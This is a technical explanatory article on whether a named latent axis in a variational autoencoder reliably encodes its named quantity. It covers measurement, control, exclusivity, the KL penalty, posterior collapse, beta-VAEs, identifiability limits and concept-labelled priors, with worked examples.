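# Can a named latent dimension in a variational autoencoder be trusted to encode the quantity it is named after?

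## What a named latent axis is and what its name claims

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a machine-learning model made of two neural networks that learn together. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the design. The encoder compresses each item of data, such as an image, into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the item from that list. The list is called the latent code, and each position in it is a latent axis. People who build or study these models often name an axis, such as "size" or "temperature", and then treat its value as if it were that quantity.

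*The Conceptual VAE* (Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues, 2022) describes a VAE trained on 3,000 computer-drawn images, each showing one coloured shape on a plain background. The shape is a square, triangle or circle; red, green or blue; small, medium or large; and at the bottom, centre or top. These properties, which vary across the generated images, are called factors. The model has six latent axes. Four are named colour, size, shape and position, and the other two are unnamed and meant to capture whatever the named ones miss. A word like "medium" covers a range of values, so a "medium" circle can be close in size to a "small" square.

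### One image through the model

When the input is an image of a large red circle in the centre, the encoder receives its pixels and returns a mean and a variance for every axis, which together describe a Gaussian (a bell curve) on that axis. For large shapes, the Gaussian on the size axis has a mean near 0.56 and a standard deviation of about 0.24. The model then draws a random value from it using $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ a random number from a standard Gaussian. If $\epsilon$ is −0.5, the size value is 0.44. Keeping the randomness in a separate $\epsilon$ lets the training procedure calculate how a small change in the encoder would have changed the result. The decoder receives the six sampled values and produces an image.

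Training lowers a loss with two parts:

$$\text{loss}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\big[-\log p(x|z)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's Gaussian and $p(x|z)$ is the decoder's distribution over images. The reconstruction term is high when the rebuilt circle differs from the original; Shaikh and colleagues use the squared difference between pixels. The KL penalty measures how far the encoder's Gaussian lies from the prior $p(z)$, which in an ordinary VAE is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 on every axis. Precise, widely separated codes make images easier to rebuild, but the penalty pushes codes to be vague and close to zero. The penalty is meant to make random codes from the prior decode into realistic images, so the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) advises raising its weight when generated samples are poor and lowering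 it when reconstructions are poor.

Neither term involves size, so an ordinary VAE could store size on any axis or spread it over several. Shaikh and colleagues say that the standard model has no pressure towards axes that match human categories. Their model adds this pressure by replacing the standard prior with a learned Gaussian for each label, so that images labelled "large" get their own target on the size axis. Other researchers train the model first, then look for an axis that seems to vary with size and name it. In both cases, people choose the name. Kalinin (2026) writes in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces* that latent coordinates are products of the reconstruction task and "are not automatically physical variables".

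### Measurement, control and exclusivity

Someone who calls an axis "size" can mean at least three different things by it.

- **Measurement:** when the encoder receives a picture, its value on the axis follows the size of the shape.
- **Control:** when a user changes the value on the axis and decodes, the size of the drawn shape follows.
- **Exclusivity:** the axis carries and changes nothing except size, and no other axis carries or changes size.

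In the coloured-shapes model, the evidence that the size axis measures size is good. Shaikh and colleagues compare the encoder's Gaussian on that axis with the learned Gaussians for "small", "medium" and "large", and the nearest one gives the right word for 99% of the 300 test images. As evidence of control, they encode a large red circle, vary only the size value, and show that the decoded circle passes smoothly from small through medium to large. A second series, starting from a blue square, shows the same change in size. These two series suggest that the axis controls size, but they are more an illustration than a test.

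Exclusivity fails in the same model that scores 99%. Plots of its encoder's output show some information about size on one of the leftover axes. The colour axis has a subtler problem, because its means separate the colours neatly but its variances form a pattern when the images are sorted by size. Neither problem hurts the classifier, which uses only one axis at a time.

An axis can also have measurement or control without the other, because measurement depends on the encoder and control depends on the decoder. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes these as two coupled models with separate parameters, the encoder being an approximate inverse of the decoder. If the inverse were exact, measurement would imply control. Suppose we raise the size value, decode it, and encode the resulting drawing. An exact inverse would return the raised value, and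 if that value tracks size, the new drawing must be larger. An approximate inverse may not return the raised value, so an axis can measure size without controlling it, or control size without measuring it.

A size axis can track size perfectly and still have no effect on the output, if another axis also encodes size and the decoder uses only that one. *Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017) describes this failure in a face-editing model, which is an autoencoder without the variational part. Its decoder receives the code along with a label for the true attribute, such as glasses or no glasses, so the label is accurate by construction. Yet without a further constraint, the decoder learns to ignore the label, and changing it has no effect on the picture. *Variation Network* (2019) explains that the rest of the code may already contain everything that reconstruction needs.

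To keep the rest of the code from duplicating the attribute, Lample and colleagues trained the encoder until a second network could no longer recover the attribute from it. Human judges then saw the requested value in 97.1% of the pictures with a swapped smile and 76.6% of those with swapped glasses. Control therefore depends partly on exclusivity, since a duplicate elsewhere in the code can stop the named axis from controlling the attribute.

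The opposite case is an axis that controls size without measuring it. Suppose setting the size value to 1.0 reliably draws a large circle, but the encoder returns 0.3 when given that drawing. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, found that a normally trained VAE does not reliably encode its decoder's own samples back to the codes that produced them. When they passed images of coloured digits through the encoder and decoder repeatedly, the images drifted. They attribute this to the loss evaluating the encoder only on the training images, so that even a perfect minimum of the loss leaves its behaviour on other images undetermined. They studied whole codes, and their result does not show how often the error affects a named axis.

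Exclusivity alone guarantees very little. An encoder that returns the same value for every input is useless, but it meets the requirement that each part of the code respond to at most one factor, as Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) point out in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*. Similarly, if a model draws every shape at one medium size and leaves its "size" axis idle, that axis meets the requirement only because it carries no information, and no other axis carries size either. Zhang and Sugiyama also construct the opposite case, a code in which every slot holds a full copy of every factor, so both size and colour can be recovered exactly from the size slot.

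### Consistency and restrictiveness

"Carries and changes nothing else, and nothing else carries or changes it" combines four statements, and a model can satisfy some without satisfying the others. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) define terms for separating them in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*. They imagine an oracle that can measure the true size, shape and colour of anything the decoder draws. The size axis has *consistency* if holding it fixed keeps the size of the drawn shape fixed, however the other axes change. It has *restrictiveness* if changing it alone changes only the size. Both properties have counterparts for the encoder, which use pictures with known factors instead of decoded ones.

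| Property | Held fixed | Varied | Must stay the same | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, decoder | size axis | other axes | drawn size | another axis also changes size |
| Restrictiveness, decoder | other axes | size axis | drawn colour, shape, position | the size axis also changes something else |
| Consistency, encoder | true size | true colour, shape, position | reading on the size axis | the size axis also carries something else |
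| Restrictiveness, encoder | true colour, shape, position | true size | readings on the other axes | another axis also carries size |

In the last column, a failure of consistency means different things for the decoder and the encoder. For the decoder, it means that other axes also affect size, while for the encoder it means that other quantities also affect the size axis. Saying only that an axis "is consistent" doesn't specify which of these failures has been ruled out.

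Neither property implies the other. The grid below shows the outputs of two imaginary decoders. Only the size axis changes along each row, and it stays fixed down each column while the other axes change.

| Decoder | Other axes | Size axis low | Size axis middle | Size axis high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | setting 1 | small red circle | medium blue circle | large green circle |
| A | setting 2 | small blue square | medium green square | large red square |
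| B | setting 1 | small red circle | medium red circle | large red circle |
| B | setting 2 | large blue square | small blue square | medium blue square |

Decoder A is consistent because size is the same throughout each column, but it is not restrictive because moving along a row also changes the colour. Decoder B is restrictive, since only the size changes along a row, but it is not consistent, since "high" means large for the circle and medium for the square. The usual picture of one object growing and shrinking shows only a single row, and B's first row alone would look like a flawless size axis.

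Shu and colleagues found two real models that match the grid, with object colour in place of size, by scoring more than ten thousand already trained models from a public collection. In one, each value of the axis always gives the same object colour, but moving the axis also changes the type of object. In the other, moving the axis changes only the colour, but which colour appears depends on the remaining axes. Such cases seem to be the exception. Shu and colleagues also trained 864 models themselves, each aimed at one of the two properties for one or more factors, and the two scores correlated strongly across these models. They could not explain the correlation, but suspect it has led many researchers to take evidence for one property as evidence for both.

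In this vocabulary, an axis *disentangles* size when it is both consistent and restrictive. A whole model is disentangled when its factors and axes match one to one. If the model also reproduces the distribution of the data, and every factor can be recovered from the image, then size is an invertible function of the size axis alone. Even then, an axis whose values run small, large, medium could still disentangle size. Shu and colleagues say explicitly that neither definition requires a steady increase.

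If large shapes in the data are mostly red, even a perfect size axis carries some information about colour. Such an axis would fail a definition that forbids all shared information, but it would still satisfy consistency, because the values that vary are redrawn from what is likely given the value held fixed. These definitions remain in use, and *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) restates them for its own model. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a competing family based on how many factors each axis captures, how many axes describe each factor, and how much information about the factor the code contains. It adds that the strict notion often applies only to toy datasets with factors fixed in advance. Nobody has the full list of factors for photographs, so "nothing else changes" can only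 refer to the factors somebody thought to check.

### Who needs which claim

Scientists who read a physical parameter off an axis need both measurement and consistency on the encoder's side; otherwise the reading changes when something unrelated changes. Sources differ on how easily they will get this. *Learning Minimal Representations of Many-Body Physics from Snapshots of a Quantum Simulator* (2025) says that when a few hidden parameters govern the data, the axes in use naturally align with them. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) says that an autoencoder's latent dimension results from an optimisation and need not match anything physical. An axis can also follow a real quantity other than the expected one. In *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2026), the single latent axis of a plain autoencoder trained on aerodynamic data tracked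 the minimum pressure coefficient. This coefficient is a result of the flow, not one of the input parameters that defined the dataset, so a researcher who assumed the axis encoded an input would have misnamed it.

Even when an axis is named correctly, distances along it may not be proportional to differences in the named quantity. In a simplified model of the VAE, Kalinin shows that the distance between two classes of image grows only with the logarithm of how different they are.

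*Inferring Planet and Disk Parameters from Protoplanetary Disk Images* (2025) shows how easily these claims are confused. It correlates 32 latent axes with physical parameters, then moves the three most important axes that correlate with the number of planets while holding the other 29 fixed. The decoded disks develop more rings and gaps. The correlations are evidence of measurement and the changing disks are evidence of control, but both concern a group of axes rather than a single one. The paper also describes the procedure as isolating the influence of planet number. That claim requires restrictiveness, which holding the other axes fixed does not establish, because the three that move may also change other properties of the disk.

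People who edit outputs need control and decoder-side restrictiveness. Someone who moves an age slider on a photo wants the person to look older but otherwise stay the same. If the edit starts from an existing picture, the encoder must first place that picture correctly, but the slider's value need not be readable as a number of years. Restrictiveness is awkward for some pairs of named quantities. *Attri-VAE* (2022) ties one axis to volume and another to maximum diameter in order to generate altered medical images, and a body can gain volume at a fixed maximum diameter only by changing its shape. Engineers who generate traffic scenarios for testing automated vehicles have similar needs to photo editors. For a VAE of that kind, *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that some physical parameters concentrate in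 one dominant dimension, "but not exclusively". An engineer who moves only that dimension may therefore get only part of the intended change.

Auditors have the hardest requirement. Suppose a lender wants to show that a decision does not depend on a sensitive attribute, so it puts the attribute on its own axis and gives the decision system only the rest of the code. The auditor needs to know that the other axes do not carry the attribute, and it matters little how well the named axis measures it. *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* (2018) discusses a VAE built for this purpose, the Variational Fair Autoencoder, and notes that the remaining code might still contain the sensitive information, particularly when it also encodes an outcome that correlates with the attribute. Even if the named axis is perfectly accurate, the others can hold a complete second copy of the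 attribute, so the auditor has to examine the unnamed axes.

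## What the KL penalty does to a single axis

The loss of an ordinary VAE uses no labels and has no term for any named quantity, but it still shapes the axes that people later name. Its KL penalty limits how much information an axis can hold and leaves some axes with none. Combined with the usual form of the encoder, the penalty also favours certain directions in the latent space over others.

### The price of using an axis

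For two Gaussians on one axis, with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1} + \frac{\sigma_1^2 + (\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma_2^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

When the second Gaussian is the standard prior, this simplifies to

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \ln \sigma^2 - 1\right)$$

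The penalty for an image is the sum of this expression over all axes. Its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

If the encoder returns a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image, the axis carries no information and its KL penalty is zero. If it returns a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for an image, the penalty is about 2.3 nats, with 0.5 from the mean and 1.8 from the small standard deviation. Once the standard deviation is small, halving it adds about 0.7 nats, or one bit, to the penalty.

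In the coloured-shapes model, the KL penalty on the size code for large shapes would be 1.1 nats against the standard prior, but it is much smaller against the model's learned Gaussian for "large".

### Why some axes switch off

Using an axis improves the objective only if it lowers the reconstruction term by more than it raises the KL penalty. A linear model gives an exact threshold. Suppose a factor moves the image along one direction in pixel space with variance $\lambda$, and the decoder models any remaining pixel differences as noise with variance $\sigma_x^2$. Let $r = \lambda/\sigma_x^2$. Using the axis optimally lowers the reconstruction term by $\tfrac12(r-1)$ nats on average and adds $\tfrac12\ln r$ to the penalty. At $r = 4$, these amounts are 1.5 and 0.7 nats. Both shrink to zero as $r$ falls to 1, and below 1 the optimal model does not use the axis.

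Researchers call this outcome posterior collapse. The encoder's Gaussian (the approximate posterior) matches the prior for every image, and the decoder ignores the axis. Whether an axis stays in use depends on how much the factor changes the pixels relative to the noise, regardless of how important the factor is to the user. A small lesion may be the most important thing in a medical scan but change too few pixels to keep an axis in use.

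Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, analyse this threshold and then measure collapse in nonlinear models. They count an axis as collapsed if its KL penalty is below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images. In models with 200 axes trained on handwritten digits, 90% of the axes collapsed with the noise variance fixed at 10, 27% at 1, and 3% at 0.1. The pattern was less regular in models trained on faces, where 81%, 3% and 33% of the axes collapsed at the same three settings.

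Lucas and colleagues also let the digit models learn the noise variance. The learned variance ended between about 1.2 and 1.3 regardless of its starting value, but the share of collapsed axes ranged from 23% to 74% depending on that starting value.

Lucas and colleagues argue that the KL penalty, which most earlier work blamed for collapse, is at most a partial explanation. The VAE loss approximates the likelihood of the data, and they prove that in a linear VAE the approximation adds no local optima that the exact likelihood lacks. A model that can explain some variation as pixel noise may do so even when its encoder is exact. They also report that a common remedy, starting with a low KL weight and raising it gradually, usually only delays the collapse until the weight reaches its normal value.

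Physicists use collapse because the number of surviving axes suggests how many hidden variables the data contain. de Schoulepnikoff, Muñoz-Gil and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable representation learning of quantum data enabled by probabilistic variational autoencoders*, trained a VAE on simulated chains of quantum spins. The first simulation varied two settings, the strength of a magnetic field and the strength of a coupling between spins, but only one axis stayed active. The researchers had expected this, because a single correlation between spins is enough to distinguish the phases. Someone who expected one axis for each setting would have had too few active axes to name.

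### A heavier penalty

A variant called the beta-VAE multiplies the KL penalty by a weight $\beta$:

$$\text{loss}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\big[-\log p(x|z)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

In the linear model, weighting the KL term by $\beta$ has the same effect on the code as multiplying the noise variance by $\beta$. A factor with $r = 4$ keeps its axis at $\beta = 1$ but reaches the threshold for losing it at $\beta = 4$. A named axis that survives becomes less precise. For a factor with $r = 100$, the encoder standard deviation rises from 0.1 at $\beta = 1$ to 0.2 at $\beta = 4$.

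The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reconstruction term. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, used $\beta = 4$ for dSprites, a standard dataset of drawn figures that vary in shape, size, rotation and position. They used $\beta = 0.0001$ for a simple synthetic dataset because an ordinary VAE switched off too many axes on it.

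People raise $\beta$ hoping to improve disentanglement. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (Shi, 2026) describes a trade-off in which a stronger penalty improves disentanglement but removes axes, while a weaker one keeps more information in a more mixed form. Shi adds a term that rewards each axis for taking a wide range of values. In the resulting dSprites models, horizontal and vertical position tend to separate from other factors, though one of them may spread over several axes. Shape and size, which take only a few values each, tend to share an axis, so naming that axis "size" would leave out the shape information it also encodes.

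### Why axes prefer some directions

An axis tends to follow one factor rather than a blend of two because of a restriction on the encoder. The encoder returns one variance per axis and no correlations, so the Gaussian it describes can stretch along the axes but not at an angle to them. Such a Gaussian is called diagonal. The standard prior doesn't explain the preference, because it is the same in every direction, and if the encoder rotates its codes and the decoder undoes the rotation, the images come out unchanged. Rolínek and colleagues assume that designers chose the diagonal form because it is convenient to compute, hence the "by accident" in their title.

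In a linear Gaussian model with two latent axes, the true posterior for a given image and decoder is the distribution of codes that could have produced the image. If its precision (one divided by the variance) is 100 in one direction and 1 in the perpendicular direction, the posterior is a long, thin ellipse, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across its width and 1 along its length.

If the latent axes line up with the ellipse, a diagonal Gaussian fits it perfectly. If they lie at 45 degrees to it, the precision matrix becomes

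$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 50.5 & 49.5 \\ 49.5 & 50.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det P = 100$$

The best diagonal Gaussian then has a precision of 50.5 on both axes, which makes it a small circle inside the ellipse. The encoder has to be precise even along the direction where precision is useless. The loss rises by

$$\tfrac12\Big[\sum_a \ln P_{aa} - \ln\det P\Big] = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{50.5^2}{100} \approx 1.6 \text{ nats per example}$$

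The size of this cost depends on how different the two precisions are.

| Precisions of the true posterior | Cost with aligned axes | Cost with axes at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1 | 0 | 1.6 nats |
| 100 and 50 | 0 | 0.06 nats |
| 100 and 100 | 0 | 0 |

When the precisions are equal the ellipse is a circle, and no direction is better than any other.

Precision is high where a small change in the code has a large effect on the output. The preferred directions are therefore those that separate large effects on the pixels from small ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) similarly finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation. Lucas and colleagues prove that the best linear VAE recovers exactly these directions if their variances differ. For nonlinear models, Rolínek and colleagues show that the noise in the codes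 pushes the decoder towards axes whose effects on the image are perpendicular near each code. This result is only local, and it assumes that every axis is either precise or switched off, which held for most of training in their experiments.

One test of this explanation replaced the encoder's diagonal covariance matrix with a full one, so that its Gaussian could tilt freely. Each model's score, from 0 to 1, measures how much better the best axis predicts a factor than the second-best axis does. On dSprites, the average score of a beta-VAE fell from 0.33 to 0.12 with the full matrix, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. The diagonal restriction clearly matters, but even with it, a score of 0.33 is far from one axis per factor.

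In a second experiment, a linear map generated the data from two factors. When both factors had the same scale, repeated runs produced axes at arbitrary angles and an average score of 0.51. Making one factor 1.2 times as large as the other raised the score to 0.76, and a ratio of 1.5 raised it to 0.98. The three cases differed only in the factors' relative effect on the data.

This effect can also keep axes from matching their intended names. Suppose a dataset contains rectangles whose width and height each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and that both affect the pixels about equally. The direction "width plus height" then has variance 1.8 and "width minus height" has variance 0.2. An ordinary VAE would tend to learn one axis for overall size and one for elongation. Axes for width and height would be rotated 45 degrees from these and would have a higher loss.

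### What unlabelled data cannot settle

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method, whatever penalty it uses, can find the right axes for every possible dataset from unlabelled data alone. The theorem covers factorised priors, in which the latent values are independent of one another. For any such prior with a density and at least two axes, infinitely many one-to-one remixings leave the distribution of codes unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one.

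With a standard Gaussian prior, a rotation is enough. Let $s$ be size and $h$ be hue, both independent standard Gaussians, and define

$$u = \frac{s+h}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{s-h}{\sqrt2}$$

Then $u$ and $v$ are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that takes $u$ and $v$, recovers $s$ and $h$, and draws the shape will produce exactly the same images with the same frequencies, but changing size alone changes both $u$ and $v$. Someone who sees only the images cannot tell whether they came from $(s,h)$ or $(u,v)$, and an encoder whose axes match one pair must mix the variables in the other.

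Locatello and colleagues convert each coordinate of a non-Gaussian prior to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. The theorem therefore still applies to priors that change under rotation, such as a uniform prior.

A diagonal encoder fits some arrangements of the factors better than others, so training a VAE favors some models over others that the data cannot distinguish. The theorem shows that no such preference is correct for all datasets, but a VAE may still separate the factors in some of them. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success needs assumptions about both the model and the data, and that these have to match. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem ignores whatever structure real data may have, and that some models may naturally settle on the true factors. The theorem also doesn't apply to training with labels,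 because they supply the information that the images leave out.

In practice, an axis that follows size in one training run may not follow it in the next, even with identical data and settings. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The method and the strength of its penalty together explained 59% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

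### Where classes meet, and where they share an axis

The argument from directions relies on factors varying smoothly, but many named quantities come in separate classes. Kalinin analyses this case in a simplified VAE, where each class is a single prototype image that the encoder maps to one Gaussian. At any point in the latent space, the decoder that minimises squared error returns an average of the prototypes, weighted by how likely each class is at that point. Two classes are separated by a wall, a band in which the decoder blends their images.

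Suppose the data consist of two equally common prototypes, $+a$ and $-a$, with codes centred at $+m$ and $-m$ and a standard deviation of $s$. The decoded image at $z$ is $a\tanh(z/\ell)$, where $\ell = s^2/m$ is the width of the wall between them. At the optimum, $m^2 + s^2 = 1$. If $s$ is 0.32, then $m$ is 0.95, the wall is 0.11 wide and each code has a KL of 1.15 nats. A larger $\beta$ might move the optimum to $s = m = 0.71$, which lowers the KL to 0.35 nats but widens the wall to 0.71. If $\beta$ rises further, the two classes merge when $\beta\sigma_x^2$ equals the squared length of $a$, the same threshold as for a continuous factor.

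Moving smoothly along an axis may therefore produce images that match no real value of the named quantity. If the training data contained only small and large discs, the middle of the "size" axis would decode to an average of the two, a small disc with a faint ring around it, rather than a medium disc.

Kalinin's experiment with a trained network supports only part of this account. On handwritten zeros and ones, a larger $\beta$ brought the centres of the two classes together, as predicted, but the measured width of the wall shrank instead of growing. Kalinin attributes the shrinkage to measuring the wall from the encoder's means alone, which leaves out the spread around them, and says the experiment does not confirm the predicted widths.

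The same analysis shows that the pull towards the axes is real, but much weaker than the example above suggests. That example's penalty of 1.6 nats assumes a fixed decoder. When Kalinin lets the two-class model readjust to a wall at 45 degrees, the extra loss is about 0.001 nats near collapse and 0.28 with well-separated classes, and it never exceeds $\tfrac12\ln 2$, or about 0.35.

Even perfect alignment does not give each factor its own axis. Kalinin compares several ways of arranging three classes that also vary along one continuous factor. The arrangement with the lowest loss puts the class and the factor on the same axis, with each class occupying its own stretch. Its loss is lower than that of every arrangement that separates them, even one that uses a third latent axis, because reusing an active axis can add less to the loss than activating another. This result describes the best solutions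 of a simplified model, which training may not reach. In Kalinin's trained two-dimensional networks with three independent factors, the third factor usually disappeared or mixed with the other two, without forming the orderly folds that the theory allows.

### Two parts of the average penalty

Averaged over the dataset, the KL penalty splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

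The first part, $I(x;z)$, is the mutual information between image and code, which measures how much the code reveals about which image produced it. The second measures how far the aggregate $q(z)$, the mixture of the encoder's Gaussians over all images, is from the prior. In the two-class example with $s = 0.32$, mutual information accounts for about 0.69 of the 1.15 nats, almost exactly the $\ln 2$ needed to tell two equally common classes apart. The other 0.46 arises because the aggregate has two separate humps, while the prior is a single standard Gaussian.

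A larger $\beta$ penalizes both parts more heavily, so it discourages encoding information about the image as well as an aggregate posterior that differs from the prior. The second part can fall to zero even when every axis is misnamed, because the mixed coordinates $u$ and $v$ have the same distribution as size and hue.

The split also gives a simple check on a named axis, because with a standard prior an axis cannot carry more information about the image than its average KL. Telling three equally common sizes apart without error takes $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 nats, so a "size" axis that averages 0.5 nats of KL cannot do it. Passing the check is only weak evidence that the name is right, since the axis may encode something other than size.

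Researchers often divide the second part again. One piece, the total correlation, measures how strongly the axes depend on one another across the dataset, and the other measures how far each axis departs from the prior. De Schoulepnikoff and colleagues weight each piece separately to penalise dependence between axes without also increasing the penalty on information. Axes can be independent without matching named quantities, as $u$ and $v$ show.

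Independence between axes may not hold for the numbers people read. Most users take the encoder's mean as the value on an axis, but training uses random samples around that mean. Locatello and colleagues found that stronger penalties generally made the sampled values less correlated across axes but the means more correlated. The exception was a method that directly penalises correlation between the means.

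## Priors that carry concept names

In the Conceptual VAE, Shaikh and colleagues replace the standard prior with twelve learned Gaussians, one for each word in the coloured-shapes data. Each Gaussian is defined on a single axis, so "red" has a mean and a variance only on the colour axis.

### How a label enters the loss

For an image $x$ with the label $c$ = (green, medium, triangle, bottom), the loss is

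$$\text{loss}(x,c) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\big[-\log p(x|z)\big] + \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_i|x)\,\|\,p(z_i|c_i)\big)$$

where $i$ runs over the axes and $c_i$ is the word for axis $i$. The training procedure compares the encoder's Gaussian on the colour axis with the one for "green", its Gaussian on the size axis with the one for "medium", and so on. Neither network receives the label: the encoder sees only pixels and the decoder sees only the sampled code. The label therefore affects training only through the KL penalty, by selecting the target on each axis. Training also moves the targets, because the means and variances of the words are parameters too.

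An older design, the conditional VAE, feeds the label to both the encoder and the decoder as an extra input and keeps the standard Gaussian as its prior. It can generate a green triangle when given that label, but no part of its latent space is reserved for "green". The decoder already receives the colour through the label, so storing it in the latent code as well would do little to improve reconstruction.

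To see why choosing a target pushes colour onto the colour axis, consider the average penalty on one axis. It splits in the same way as the penalty of an ordinary VAE, but within each label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z_i|x)\,\|\,p(z_i|c_i))\big] = I(x;z_i\,|\,c_i) + \mathbb{E}_{c_i}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z_i|c_i)\,\|\,p(z_i|c_i))\big]$$

The mutual information now measures only what the axis encodes about the image beyond its own label. If the encoder returned the "red" Gaussian for every red image and did the same for green and blue, the colour axis would have no penalty, even though its values would distinguish the three colours. With a standard prior, the penalty for encoding the same information would be at least 1.1 nats. Encoding size on the colour axis as well would add a penalty.

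No term in the loss directly rewards separate Gaussians. The penalty on the colour axis could be zero even if "red", "green" and "blue" all had the same Gaussian. The Gaussians separate because the decoder needs the colour to rebuild the image, and storing it on the colour axis adds the least to the penalty. If a label had no effect on the pixels, its Gaussians would not separate. The penalty also doesn't prevent the encoder from storing size on the colour axis, and the encoder will do so if this improves reconstruction by more than it increases the penalty.

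*V-CEM* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that represents each concept by a vector instead of a single axis. Each concept has two learned means, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a KL term pulls the vector towards the appropriate mean. The weight on this term controls how much else the vector can hold, from little beyond presence or absence at a heavy weight to anything about the input at a weight of zero. *V-CEM* uses a weight of 0.05 and adds a separate loss that trains the concept predictions on labels.

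### Reading a word off an axis

The classifier picks the word with the nearest Gaussian on an axis. This rule follows from the loss because all words are equally likely beforehand and the reconstruction term is the same for every word, so only the KL terms differ. The rule is approximate because the loss only bounds the likelihood.

Suppose the encoder places a reddish shape at a mean of 0.75 with a log-variance of −4, which is a standard deviation of about 0.14. The published Gaussian for "red" has a mean of 0.83 and a log-variance of −3.56, so

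$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{red}) = \tfrac12\left[-3.56 + 4 + \frac{e^{-4} + (0.75-0.83)^2}{e^{-3.56}} - 1\right] \approx 0.15$$

The same calculation for the other colours gives much larger distances.

| Word | Mean | Log-variance | KL from the example image, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | −0.77 | −4.23 | 79 |
| green | −0.08 | −4.31 | 26 |
| red | 0.83 | −3.56 | 0.15 |

The model's test accuracy is 100% for colour and shape, 99% for size and 97% for position. The way the data were generated helps explain the differences. The three hue ranges have gaps between them and the shapes are discrete, but "small" ends at the scale where "medium" begins, and the position ranges also touch. An image encoded on the size axis at a mean of 0.1 and a log-variance of −4 is almost equally far from "medium" (1.7 nats) and "large" (2.0 nats). Shaikh and colleagues attribute the errors to borderline images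 that people would also struggle to classify.

The reported model was chosen for its accuracy on a separate development set of 300 images, so its scores describe a good training run. The paper says that a large proportion of random starting points gave good accuracies, but it does not report how often the problems with exclusivity occurred across those runs.

### Images with missing labels

Real datasets rarely have a label for every quantity in every image. Shaikh and colleagues fill each gap with a special label, "any", whose prior is an equal mixture of the Gaussians for that axis:

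$$p(z_i\,|\,\text{any}) = \tfrac13\sum_{w} p(z_i\,|\,w)$$

The sum runs over the three words $w$ for the axis. The KL divergence from a mixture has no exact formula, so the paper estimates it with 1,000 random samples.

For the reddish shape above, the penalty against "any" is about 0.15 + $\ln 3$, or 1.25 nats, because the two distant colours contribute almost nothing to the mixture at that point. An image encoded equally close to "green" would have a similar penalty, so "any" pulls an image towards one of the three clusters but does not determine which. Placing the image in the correct cluster depends on what the networks learn from images that have a colour label.

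| Labels per image | Training images | Labels in total | Colour | Size | Shape | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The test accuracies stay high, but the total number of labels is the same in all three experiments. The labels can be spread over more images, with some loss of accuracy for size and position when each image has only one label. The results do not show that fewer labels are enough, and Shaikh and colleagues say they did not study how much data the model needs. Training with one label per image was also harder. It worked after they tripled the penalty on the labelled axis and divided the penalty on each "any" axis by three.

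A mixture prior does not need words. *PDGMM-VAE* (2026) gives every axis its own mixture of Gaussians, so the axes can follow differently shaped distributions. Without labels, however, nothing connects a mixture component to "red" or an axis to colour.

### What the accuracy cannot reveal

The classifier does not use this model's leftover axes, so the size information on one of them cannot affect accuracy. Even a complete copy of every label on those axes would not change any score.

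The colour classification uses the variances on the colour axis, which also carry some information about size, but they have little effect on the result. If the log-variance of the reddish shape rises from −4 to −3, its distance from "red" rises from 0.15 to 0.21 nats, and its distance from "green" stays near 26. The encoder could therefore use a wider Gaussian for one size than for another without changing the colour classification.

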